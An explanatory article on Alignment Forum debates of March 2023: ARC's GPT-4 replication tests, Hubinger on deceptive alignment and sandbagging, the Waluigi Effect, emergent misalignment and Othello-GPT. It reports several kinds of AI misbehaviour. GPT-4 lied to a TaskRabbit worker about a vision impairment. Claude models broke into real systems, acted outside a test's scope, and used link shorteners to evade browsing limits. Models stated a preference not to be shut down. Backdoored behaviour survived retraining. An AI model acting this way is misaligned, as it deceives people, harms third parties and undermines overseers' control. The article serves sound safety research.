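# The Alignment Forum in March 2023: GPT-4, the pause letter and the Waluigi Effect

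## The Alignment Forum and the tests of GPT-4

The AI Alignment Forum is a public website for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. It officially opened on 29 October 2018, replacing the older Agent Foundations Forum, according to Pablo (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum. It shares its software with LessWrong, a larger site for discussing reasoning, philosophy and AI, and everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

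Anyone can read the Forum, but few people can post to it directly. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, about 50 to 100 members may post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Most work at research organisations such as OpenAI and DeepMind, or with people who do. Everyone else's submissions appear on LessWrong immediately, and the Forum decides within three days whether to accept them too, under the rules in *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*. Membership grows slowly. An administrator responding to the complaint in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* wrote that the site invites people in rounds and does not respond to individual applications.

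Most of the month's argument concerned large language models (LLMs), which developers make in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a great deal of text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and is then adjusted to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, including rude or false text. The second stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training makes the LLM more likely to give answers that the second network scores highly.

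In February 2023 the public saw how badly a model produced this way could behave. Microsoft had opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and in long conversations the chatbot often called itself Sydney, its internal code name. It insulted users, threatened some of them, and told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. On 14 March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on a version of the same model. LessWrong readers had therefore had five weeks to argue about GPT-4's behavior before Microsoft identified the model.

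A thread about the tests that preceded GPT-4's release soon appeared. Beth Barnes, who led the tests, then described her team's work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did*. Cleo Nardo argued that training a chatbot to be good makes its opposite easier to bring out, and Neel Nanda examined a small network that plays the board game Othello. Two link posts shared the open letter for a pause in training and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. The table gives each post's LessWrong points (votes weighted by the voter's standing) and number of comments, both from an undated later count.

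| Date (March 2023) | Author | Post or subject | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cleo Nardo | The Waluigi Effect | 630 | 187 |
| 14 | nz | Link to OpenAI's GPT-4 release | 151 | 149 |
| 15 | Christopher King | ARC's tests of GPT-4 | 116 | 22 |
| 15 | Evan Hubinger | Towards understanding-based safety evaluations | 164 | 16 |
| 19 | Barnes | ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude | 233 | 54 |
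| 29 | Zach Stein-Perlman | Link to the pause letter | 126 | 123 |
| 29 | jacquesthibs | Link to Yudkowsky's *TIME* article | 298 | 297 |
| 29 | Neel Nanda | Othello-GPT's linear world representation | 211 | 26 |

Hubinger's post is on both the Forum and LessWrong. The public argument over ARC's tests took place in LessWrong's comment threads, where people outside the Forum's small membership could join in.

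### How ARC tested GPT-4

With GPT-4, OpenAI published a "system card", a document about the model's risks. Most of it covered familiar harms such as dangerous advice, but OpenAI also reported that ARC had examined whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI called this risk speculative and said the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing this.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and had earlier helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, explained on LessWrong why ARC chose this question. Some of the simplest stories of an AI takeover begin with an unmonitored model that acquires money and computers and copies itself. Christiano wrote that this ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, but that testing for it ties a model's capabilities to a concrete risk. A fixed set of exam questions, in Christiano's view, does this less and less well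 as models improve.

ARC's team first told the model, in a prompt, that it was running on a cloud server and had commands for running code, using a web browser, and handing tasks to fresh copies of itself. The model could also reason in writing before it acted. The team added text that gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. The model then wrote plans, and the researchers judged whether those plans could plausibly work.

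After that they tested the individual steps. The model proposed an action, a researcher carried it out on a real server, and the output went back into the prompt before the model proposed the next one. This was slow, but the model had to deal with real error messages and web pages, difficulties it could have skipped over if asked only to describe what it would do. When the model failed, the researchers sometimes corrected its mistake by hand and let it carry on, which showed whether it had been one error away from succeeding or further off.

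The researchers simulated some of the environment. Where a step could have harmed somebody, the target was an ARC employee or a person who had agreed to take part. For some illegal or dangerous steps, the researchers told the model that it had succeeded, to see what it would do next. Other people did not know they were dealing with a model. In the episode that newspapers reported, GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and a worker hired through TaskRabbit asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote that it had a vision impairment. An ARC researcher was copying the messages back and forth, and would have taken over the conversation if the model had written something likely to distress the worker.

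Barnes reported that the models could not make and carry out such plans on their own, though they had some success, not reliably, with components such as simple browsing, getting people to do things for them and long-term planning. ARC's own prompt supplied the goal of gaining power, so the finding concerns what GPT-4 could do if someone set it that goal, not whether it would pursue power unasked. The CAPTCHA episode is better evidence of skill at deception than of the deceitful character many readers saw in it.

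ARC acknowledged the weaknesses of its testing. Barnes called it insufficient "for many reasons", and Christiano did not think it yet gave convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had given ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released version, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving some problems. Both improvements were relevant to the difficulties that had limited the earlier versions.

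Christiano thought the most serious gap in the tests was the lack of fine-tuning. To fine-tune a model is to train it further on examples of a particular kind of work, which changes the network itself. ARC could change only the prompt. A model that failed a task when prompted might therefore succeed if OpenAI, or a thief with a copy of the network, trained it for that task. ARC's fuller report later in 2023 made the same distinction. The team concluded that ordinary users who could not fine-tune the GPT-4 and Claude models it had tested had very little chance of bringing them near the threshold for autonomous replication. But *ARC Evals new report* also warns that fine-tuning by a developer, even for unrelated purposes, can significantly raise the relevant abilities, as can better software around the model.

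### Was the test itself a risk?

The system card said little about precautions, and several LessWrong readers were alarmed to read that the model had reached cloud servers and members of the public during testing. One commenter compared this with spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport baggage hall to see whether a pandemic followed, when a high-security laboratory was available. The commenter did not believe that GPT-4 was dangerous but objected to the precedent, because the same procedure applied to some future GPT-6 might be the last test anybody ran. Another reader was dismayed that people who had spent years urging caution on everyone else seemed to have been careless themselves.

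Christiano replied that ARC had to handle such risks carefully, but that its evaluation was much less likely to lead to a takeover than the release of GPT-4, let alone the training of GPT-5. He saw a bigger danger in underestimating a model. Another defender of the tests, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 80 percent, pointed out that OpenAI's own staff had been talking to GPT-4 for far longer and with fewer precautions, and that the company was going to release it within weeks unless ARC found something very bad. In the Ebola analogy, ARC was like a laboratory testing a virus that had come from a wet market and was about to go back there.

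This answer seems right for GPT-4. If the public is about to get a model anyway, a few supervised sessions add little exposure and might give a reason to stop. But the answer depends on two conditions that may not hold for later models. The developer must be about to release the system in a form at least as dangerous as the one under test, and the supervisor must be able to recognise a harmful action before passing it on. The critics attacked the second condition, arguing that a person relaying messages for a much cleverer model cannot tell which ones are safe. ARC's defenders had no general answer to this, though they did not need one for GPT-4.

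Apart from any risk of escape, publishing a method for testing whether a model can act on its own also teaches people how to make models do so. ARC's team conceded this in *Managing risks of our own work*. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early program that ran GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal chosen by the user, said that the system card's description of ARC's tests had inspired him. The team thought that somebody would soon have built something similar anyway, but it left complete transcripts out of its later report.

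In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Barnes said she would like someone to check the safety of potentially very dangerous systems before developers build them, and certainly before the systems get access to the internet. ARC's procedure in 2023 did not follow that order, since GPT-4 already existed and the test itself used the internet.

### Hubinger's objection to tests of behaviour

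Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, welcomed ARC's work. In an argument published on 15 March, Hubinger said that testing a model's behaviour is a reasonable way to find out what it can do, but may fail to show whether it is aligned exactly when that matters.

The argument depends on deceptive alignment, in which a model with other aims behaves well in tests because it is being tested. Hubinger added that a model without such aims might still predict, and so imitate, what a deceptive AI would do. An examiner who looks for deception in a finished model has to catch a capable opponent that is trying to evade detection, a problem developers avoid if they prevent deception from arising. Checking a model for safety could therefore be harder than training a safe one, although people expect inspection to be easier.

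A deceptive model could fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Hubinger's answer was that the examiner can fine-tune the model on the task. This training rewards success directly, so to keep failing, the model would have to interfere with its own training, which is much harder than faking good behaviour during a test. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, so it could not see how much better the model could get, and its tests lacked the step on which Hubinger's confidence in capability tests rests. Nobody had reason to think that GPT-4 was sandbagging in 2023, but ARC's method at the time could not have ruled that out in a stronger model.

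Hubinger also feared that a bad standard would become entrenched. If passing behavioural tests by an outside auditor who never sees inside the model became the accepted way to show it was "safe", companies would have little reason to do the harder work.

Hubinger instead proposed understanding-based evaluations, which would test whether a company could explain what sort of model its training had produced and why. Behavioural tests would remain, partly because they might catch a first deceptive model that others could study. Capability tests would determine how well a developer had to understand its model, with more capable models requiring better understanding. Hubinger thought the public would find this reasonable because people expect the same of other industries.

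Hubinger acknowledged that nobody knew how to measure such understanding. One candidate was causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research. A researcher writes down which parts of a network produce some behaviour, replaces the activity in the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Hubinger objected that an empty explanation passes this test. If a researcher declares the whole network relevant to everything, there is nothing to replace, so the behaviour survives and the researcher has learned nothing. Redwood's researchers answered that they were working on part of this problem. Another idea in the comments involved retraining the model, which for a frontier model would cost about as much as the original training run. The post makes a good case against relying on behavioural tests for alignment, but it leaves its own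 replacement for them as an open research problem.

### From four minutes to beyond the scale

ARC's evaluation team became an independent organisation in December 2023 and took the name METR. (METR still lists ARC's first account of the GPT-4 tests, dated 17 March 2023, among its publications.) It has since replaced the single question about replication with a running measurement, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long each one takes them. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

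p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, not how long the model can run. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

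GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes. METR puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which it added in February 2026, at about 12 hours. That is 180 times GPT-4's figure, or seven and a half doublings in just under three years. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95 percent confidence interval Cotra gave runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the set were long enough to make the model fail, and for many of the long ones METR had only guesses at how long a human would take.

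Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the first few doublings after it were easier than the later ones, which took models from half an hour to many hours.

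By May 2026 METR was marking every estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above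 the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

ARC's cautious "probably not yet" of 2023 thus described a model that failed at most software tasks longer than a few minutes, and it was soon out of date. The terms on which evaluators get access to models have changed less. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, METR (2026) used the same kind of interface that customers use, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

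### Live access in 2026

The airport analogy looked less overwrought in 2026 than it had in 2023. Tests with live access had by then affected outsiders, though less dramatically than the commenters had feared. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. In a separate set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs.

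Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers more ordinary work and groups the cases into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nonetheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

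This supports the critics' worry about precedent, though it does not refute Christiano's judgement about GPT-4, and none of it resembles a model copying itself to escape human control. The worry is stronger now because both conditions behind ARC's reply have weakened. In 2023 every action the model took in the outside world went through a researcher. Anthropic's first search for the break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, too many for anyone to approve each action by hand. In the security tests run by Anthropic and the Institute, the models also ran without the cyber safeguards used in public releases, so in that respect they were less restrained than the models customers would get. The Institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

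## The Waluigi Effect: an argument about how chatbots turn bad

On 3 March, Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) suggested that Microsoft's attempt to make Sydney polite had helped cause the chatbot's bad behaviour in February. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where Luigi is a hero and Waluigi is his evil counterpart. Nardo uses "luigi" for the well-behaved character a developer wants and "waluigi" for its opposite, which may pretend to be the luigi.

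The post makes three separate claims. The first is that training a model to have a good property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. The second is that long conversations tend to end with the model acting as the waluigi. The third is that RLHF cannot get rid of waluigis and may make them worse. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a reader can accept one and reject the other two.

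### A model as a mixture of characters

Nardo starts from simulator theory, a view of LLMs that many LessWrong readers already knew. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text by all sorts of writers, so on this view the network imitates whatever process could have produced the text in front of it. When it continues a dialogue, it produces characters, which the theory calls simulacra. The text so far usually fits several characters, and the model's prediction is a weighted average of what each would write next:

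P(next token) = Σ aₛ · Pₛ(next token)

Here Pₛ is the probability that character s would write that token, and aₛ is the character's current weight. New text changes the weights roughly by Bayes's rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability that the character would have written that text, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If a character would never have written the last line, its weight drops to almost nothing.

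This explains why it helps to introduce a chatbot as smart and honest, since people described that way online tend to give correct answers. It also predicts that exaggeration will backfire. A character with an IQ of 9,000 is the kind found in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to serve the plot. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, because the model has to interpret that sentence too.

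In Nardo's main example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Bob may be sincere, but a reader who found this on the first page of a novel might suspect that he lives under a dictatorship that bans croissants and is saying what the police want to hear. The model gives some weight to two versions of Bob, the luigi who hates croissants and the waluigi who secretly loves them, and the dialogue so far fits both.

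Nardo admitted in the comments that the same predictions can come from many different sets of characters, and that without some way to choose among the sets, the theory is "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". That makes it hard to settle whether a polite answer came from a luigi or from a waluigi pretending to be one.

### Does good training bring the opposite closer?

Nardo gives three explanations for the effect and says they are the same explanation in different words. One is that rules tend to appear in texts where people break them. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants probably has users who discuss pink elephants, and a model could learn this pattern and extend it to rules not seen in training.

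Another explanation concerns information. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits with a number for each, such as polite +0.8 and racist −0.7. Nearly all the information goes into specifying what politeness or racism is, and very little into the plus or minus sign. Nardo first puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, but then prefers to use −log₂ of the probability that the model gives a character in advance. If a particular luigi starts at one in a million, bringing it out takes about 20 bits of prompting or training. Its waluigi might be just as rare to begin with, but once the developer has found the luigi, getting the waluigi only requires flipping the signs.

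The last explanation is that plots pair heroes with their opposites, so a reader who meets the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can partly predict Cruella De Vil.

The arguments from rules and plots concern what a model predicts when given a description. They would apply to a model that nobody had fine-tuned, so they explain little about what training adds. The argument from information does address training, but it is incomplete because the model has already learned what politeness and rudeness are in pretraining. If fine-tuning only steers the model among characters it learned in pretraining, a rude character took just as little information to specify before fine-tuning. One commenter made much the same point, and doubted that RLHF could make a model more inclined to be rude when the training never rewards a rude answer.

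The same commenter thought the evidence came mostly from Bing, where poor fine-tuning could explain what people saw. The commenter cited ChatGPT as a model that fine-tuning had made harder to lead into bad behavior. Capability was another confounder, since a more capable model can follow stranger prompts whether or not anyone has trained it to be good. The commenter wanted Nardo to register predictions in advance and then run blind tests on base and fine-tuned models.

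That comparison matters more because the term has acquired a weaker meaning. The Forum's tag page, *Waluigi Effect*, defines the effect as how easily a prompt can switch a chatbot to the opposite personality. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules, show that such switches happen. They would support Nardo's claim only if the switch had been harder before the chatbot was trained to behave well.

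Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a mathematical version of the claim. They too treat a model as a combination of components, but they multiply the components' probabilities where Nardo averages them:

P(o) ∝ Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

The weights βᵢ add up to one. Suppose the weight of the Luigi component rises by δ, while the model's log-probabilities as a whole move by no more than ε. Then, to a first approximation:

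rise in opposed components ≥ δ‖v‖² − ε‖v‖ − fall in Luigi-like components

Here v is the direction in which Luigi pushes the log-probabilities, and ‖v‖ is the size of the push. Each component's rise or fall is weighted by how strongly that component pushes with or against Luigi. If someone strengthens Luigi and the output hardly changes, something else must have cancelled the push.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the output hardly changes, but developers train chatbots precisely to change their output. Once ε reaches δ‖v‖, the guaranteed rise is zero. The assumption has some basis, since developers usually penalise large departures from the original model. But the weights must add up to one, so if Luigi and Waluigi both gain, some other component loses, and if that component resembles Luigi, the guarantee shrinks again. Lee and colleagues offer the result as a theoretical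 baseline and treat "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as convenient names for parts of a probability model. The result gives a condition under which Nardo's claim would hold, but doesn't establish whether real training meets it.

### Do conversations end with the waluigi?

The claim about long conversations depends on the luigi being easier to rule out than the waluigi. If Bob praises croissants, he can't be the luigi, because a sincere croissant-hater would never do that. But he could still be the waluigi after insulting them, because the waluigi only pretends to hate croissants. Nardo therefore conjectured that waluigis are attractor states, which a system falls into and then stays in, and that any long enough conversation would reach one.

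Leo Gao objected in the comments that steady good behaviour is evidence too. Each step without a slip makes the luigi a little more likely, so a slip is certain only if the luigi had no chance to begin with. Vivek Hebbar supplied an example. The luigi always writes A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a probability of one half. After n As in a row:

P(waluigi) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

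The chance that the character is a waluigi is one third after one A, one fifth after two and 1/1025 after ten. The chance that a B comes next shrinks so fast that the chance of ever seeing one never exceeds 50 percent, which is the chance that the character was a waluigi from the start.

Tom Shlomi replied that a real model can take only a limited amount of text into account, called its context window. Suppose the window holds ten steps, and a waluigi keeps writing B once it has written it. The window never contains more than ten As, so the waluigi's probability never falls below 1/1025 and the chance of a B stays at 1/2050 or more at every step. A B is therefore certain to appear eventually if the text continues forever. After the switch, the window fills with Bs and the luigi cannot return. Abram Demski agreed that a model with limited memory cannot keep accumulating small pieces of evidence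 for the luigi, which makes a switch inevitable in the long run.

How long the run must be depends on the numbers used. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, including a more careful waluigi that slips only once in a hundred steps.

| How often the waluigi slips | Steps remembered | Lowest probability of waluigi | Average wait for a slip, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 0.1% | 2,050 |
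| 1 in 2 | 20 | 0.0001% | 2.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 47% | 210 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.3 million |

With a short memory, the careful waluigi appears sooner than the clumsy one, because ten good steps are almost no evidence against it. As the memory grows, the switch to either one soon takes longer than any ordinary conversation. Shlomi and Demski were right about the limit, but Gao's objection comes closer to describing a chatbot that can remember a long exchange.

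Nardo accepted that Gao might be right about the mathematics, and suggested that training had already eliminated waluigis as clumsy as Hebbar's. The ones left would each misbehave only after a particular phrase. Good behaviour before then would be no evidence against them, but the length of the conversation wouldn't matter either, only whether somebody said the phrase. In reply to the argument from memory, Nardo wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable", because a model can get stuck in other ways, such as by repeating one word endlessly. This left the more modest claim that a single line can destroy confidence in the luigi, which grows slowly.

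Even that depends on which stories the model has learned. Fiction has plenty of gruff characters with good hearts, and villains who reform. Nardo guessed that these had little influence and pointed to the published transcripts, in which Sydney turned rude and never became polite again. Another commenter had seen Bing's chatbot go back to apologising and suggesting a web search, and had seen ChatGPT give one harmful answer and then behave normally. Nardo asked why the normal behaviour should count as a luigi rather than a waluigi in disguise. If normal behaviour can always be a disguise, no conversation could count against the conjecture. The commenter was about 90 percent confident that ChatGPT was not pretending, and replied that sincere helpfulness was the simpler explanation and fitted almost everything it did.

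### Can RLHF remove it?

A waluigi that pretends well gives the answers human raters like, so RLHF does not penalize it. Nardo concluded from this that RLHF is an "irreparably inadequate" solution to alignment and probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

The experimental support came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of test questions, then put the questions to models of different sizes with different amounts of RLHF. Some models gave answers that expressed a preference not to be shut down, a willingness to coordinate with other AIs, or an awareness of being language models. According to the summary that Nardo quotes, most of these tendencies grew with model size and the number of RLHF steps.

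That is a good reason to distrust RLHF but weak evidence for waluigis. The models gave these answers openly when asked. A model that says it would rather not be shut down has an unwelcome trait, but it isn't hiding that trait behind the opposite one. Nardo also cited signs that RLHF makes models more likely to fall into attractor states. A commenter replied that those models had not gone through RLHF. The commenter added that if Bing's chatbot had received less RLHF than ChatGPT, as many on LessWrong suspected, its bad behaviour was no argument against the method.

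The commenter cfoster0 asked how RLHF would strengthen a waluigi that never shows itself in training. Training strengthens a character relative to the luigi only if the character changes some answer that the raters then reward. Many imaginable characters would pass RLHF, including one that acts like the luigi for a while and then rants about toaster ovens, and nobody worries about that one. Nardo suggested picturing a thousand characters, with RLHF killing off the badly behaved ones until the rest learned to hide. But training makes small adjustments to a single network, as another commenter pointed out, and that network doesn't contain separate characters that can observe what happens to the others.

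Someone later in the thread made a more concrete proposal, that part of a network might produce good behaviour when an internal quantity is positive and the opposite when it is negative. If the quantity stays positive throughout training, RLHF will strengthen that part and never correct what it does when the quantity is negative. The proposer had found neurons in GPT-2, a small early model, that normally take only slightly negative values but turn positive under an unusual prompt. In a second check, a simple agent trained to balance a pole became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its usual value. Somebody replied that incompetence is not the opposite of competence. A waluigi would have to be good at the wrong task, and this agent had only failed at its own.

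Half of Nardo's claim still holds after this exchange. RLHF can correct only what appears in training, so it may well leave something bad untouched. For the other half, that RLHF makes the hidden character stronger, participants in the thread offered a conjecture but no demonstration.

### What later experiments found

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a model's character. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It mostly disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent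 on 48 questions fixed in advance.

This result differs from the Waluigi Effect, though people sometimes cite it as an example. Nardo claimed that good training makes bad behaviour easier to elicit, whereas here bad training produced more bad behaviour than expected. The experiment still supports simulator theory. Almost identical code had very different effects depending on its apparent purpose, and one natural explanation is that the model revises its estimate of what sort of character would write the code. The rival explanation is that training adjusts machinery that many behaviours share.

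Later work found traces of such characters inside models. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues got the same broad effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, and that models trained on different narrow subjects shifted in nearly the same internal direction. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. One feature, which they associated with a toxic persona, predicted emergent misalignment and controlled it. Anthropic's researchers extracted "persona vectors", directions that correspond to character traits. The further fine-tuning moved a model along one of these directions, the more strongly it showed the trait, so the researchers proposed using the vectors to flag suspicious data before training.

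Nadaf tested whether such a structure causes the behaviour, using one open model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf ran the model on identical answers twice, first with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless, then with one describing the same speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to a model without the bad training raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent.

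So a small internal change can turn a well-behaved model into a badly behaved one, much as Nardo's argument from plus and minus signs would suggest. Testing the claim about training, though, would require measuring the same directions before and after a developer turns the base model into an assistant, and Nadaf examined only the finished assistant. Another limit is that blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found: in Nadaf's training runs on code, the insecure examples produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time and the educational ones 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

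Some findings hint that the source of the bad behavior predates the model's training as an assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activity before bad fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. This worked with the pretrained model as well as the assistant. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that bad fine-tuning of four open models strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened features related to being an assistant. Turning up single features in aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features responsible, and repeatedly found stories about villains and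 domination.

This is the best evidence so far for Nardo's account of where bad characters come from. It fits the argument from plots, except that models seem to contain the villains already, whether or not anyone has trained them to play a hero. Commenters in 2023 had asked whether developers could leave such fiction out of the training data. One expected the problem mostly to go away as models were trained on more conversations in which an AI assistant stays helpful or recovers from a small lapse. Early models had been trained on few of these and had to infer the assistant's role from human characters.

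Bad fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, a possibility that simulator theory leaves out. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this breakdown from a shift of the assistant towards harmful characters. To tell the two apart, it proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in the role of other characters. If the assistant still turned bad, the shift alone would be enough to explain it.

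Dubiński and colleagues (2026), whose work *Knowingly Wrong* also describes, provide the most relevant result on whether good training removes a bad character. They trained models to misbehave only when certain words or contexts were present. They then tested whether they could prevent or remove the misbehaviour by diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning the model afterwards on harmless examples, or using inoculation prompting (asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model does not adopt it as a general habit). With each remedy, the models looked fine on general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training. Nadaf likewise found that the tendency remained after three ways of editing a model's weights following bad training. Nardo had predicted something close to this for RLHF, but in these experiments the researchers had trained the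 bad character into the models themselves.

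## Othello-GPT: an experiment on what a small model represents

On 29 March Neel Nanda published an experiment on Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers can inspect this network, whereas the people arguing about Nardo's post could not inspect Bing's chatbot to check whether it contained a waluigi. The moves so far in a game determine exactly what is on the board, and the experiment tested whether the network computes the state of the board from them.

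In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and the same disc may flip many times in a game. A list of moves shows where each new disc was placed but not which discs flipped.

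The Othello-GPT experiment examined a dispute about LLMs on a small scale. Some researchers thought that LLMs only memorise surface statistics, such as which words tend to occur together. Others thought that learning to predict text could also produce a world model, an internal representation of the state of affairs that produced the text.

### A board that linear probes could not find

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the network was trained only to predict the next one. The researchers didn't give it the rules or any indication that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorised games can't explain this. Another copy,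 trained without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent on ordinary games.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the network's activations, the 512 numbers that each layer produces for every move. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the activations point in a fixed direction. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 percent for a network with random weights. A non-linear probe, a small two-layer network, was wrong on only 1.7 percent. On the random network, it was wrong on at least 25 percent.

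The failure of the linear probes mattered because many interpretability researchers assumed the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in their activations. There is good reason to expect this, since much of a network's computation is multiplication and addition, which lets later layers easily use anything stored along a direction. If Othello-GPT stored its board in a nonlinear form and still used it, reverse-engineering networks would be much harder than these researchers had hoped.

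The success of the non-linear probe raised a different worry, that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. At the extreme, it could extract the list of moves from the activations and play through the game to find the board. The poor results on the random network were evidence against this, but causal interventions provided better evidence. In these experiments, researchers change a network's activations and check whether its output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations, layer after layer, until the probe's output indicated a disc of the other colour there. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even on boards that no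 legal game could produce.

### From black and white to mine and theirs

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda accepted that the interventions had found something real but distrusted the method. Adjusting hundreds of numbers until a probe gives the desired answer can push a network into states it would never reach by itself. He thought much simpler tools should work if researchers had really understood the representation.

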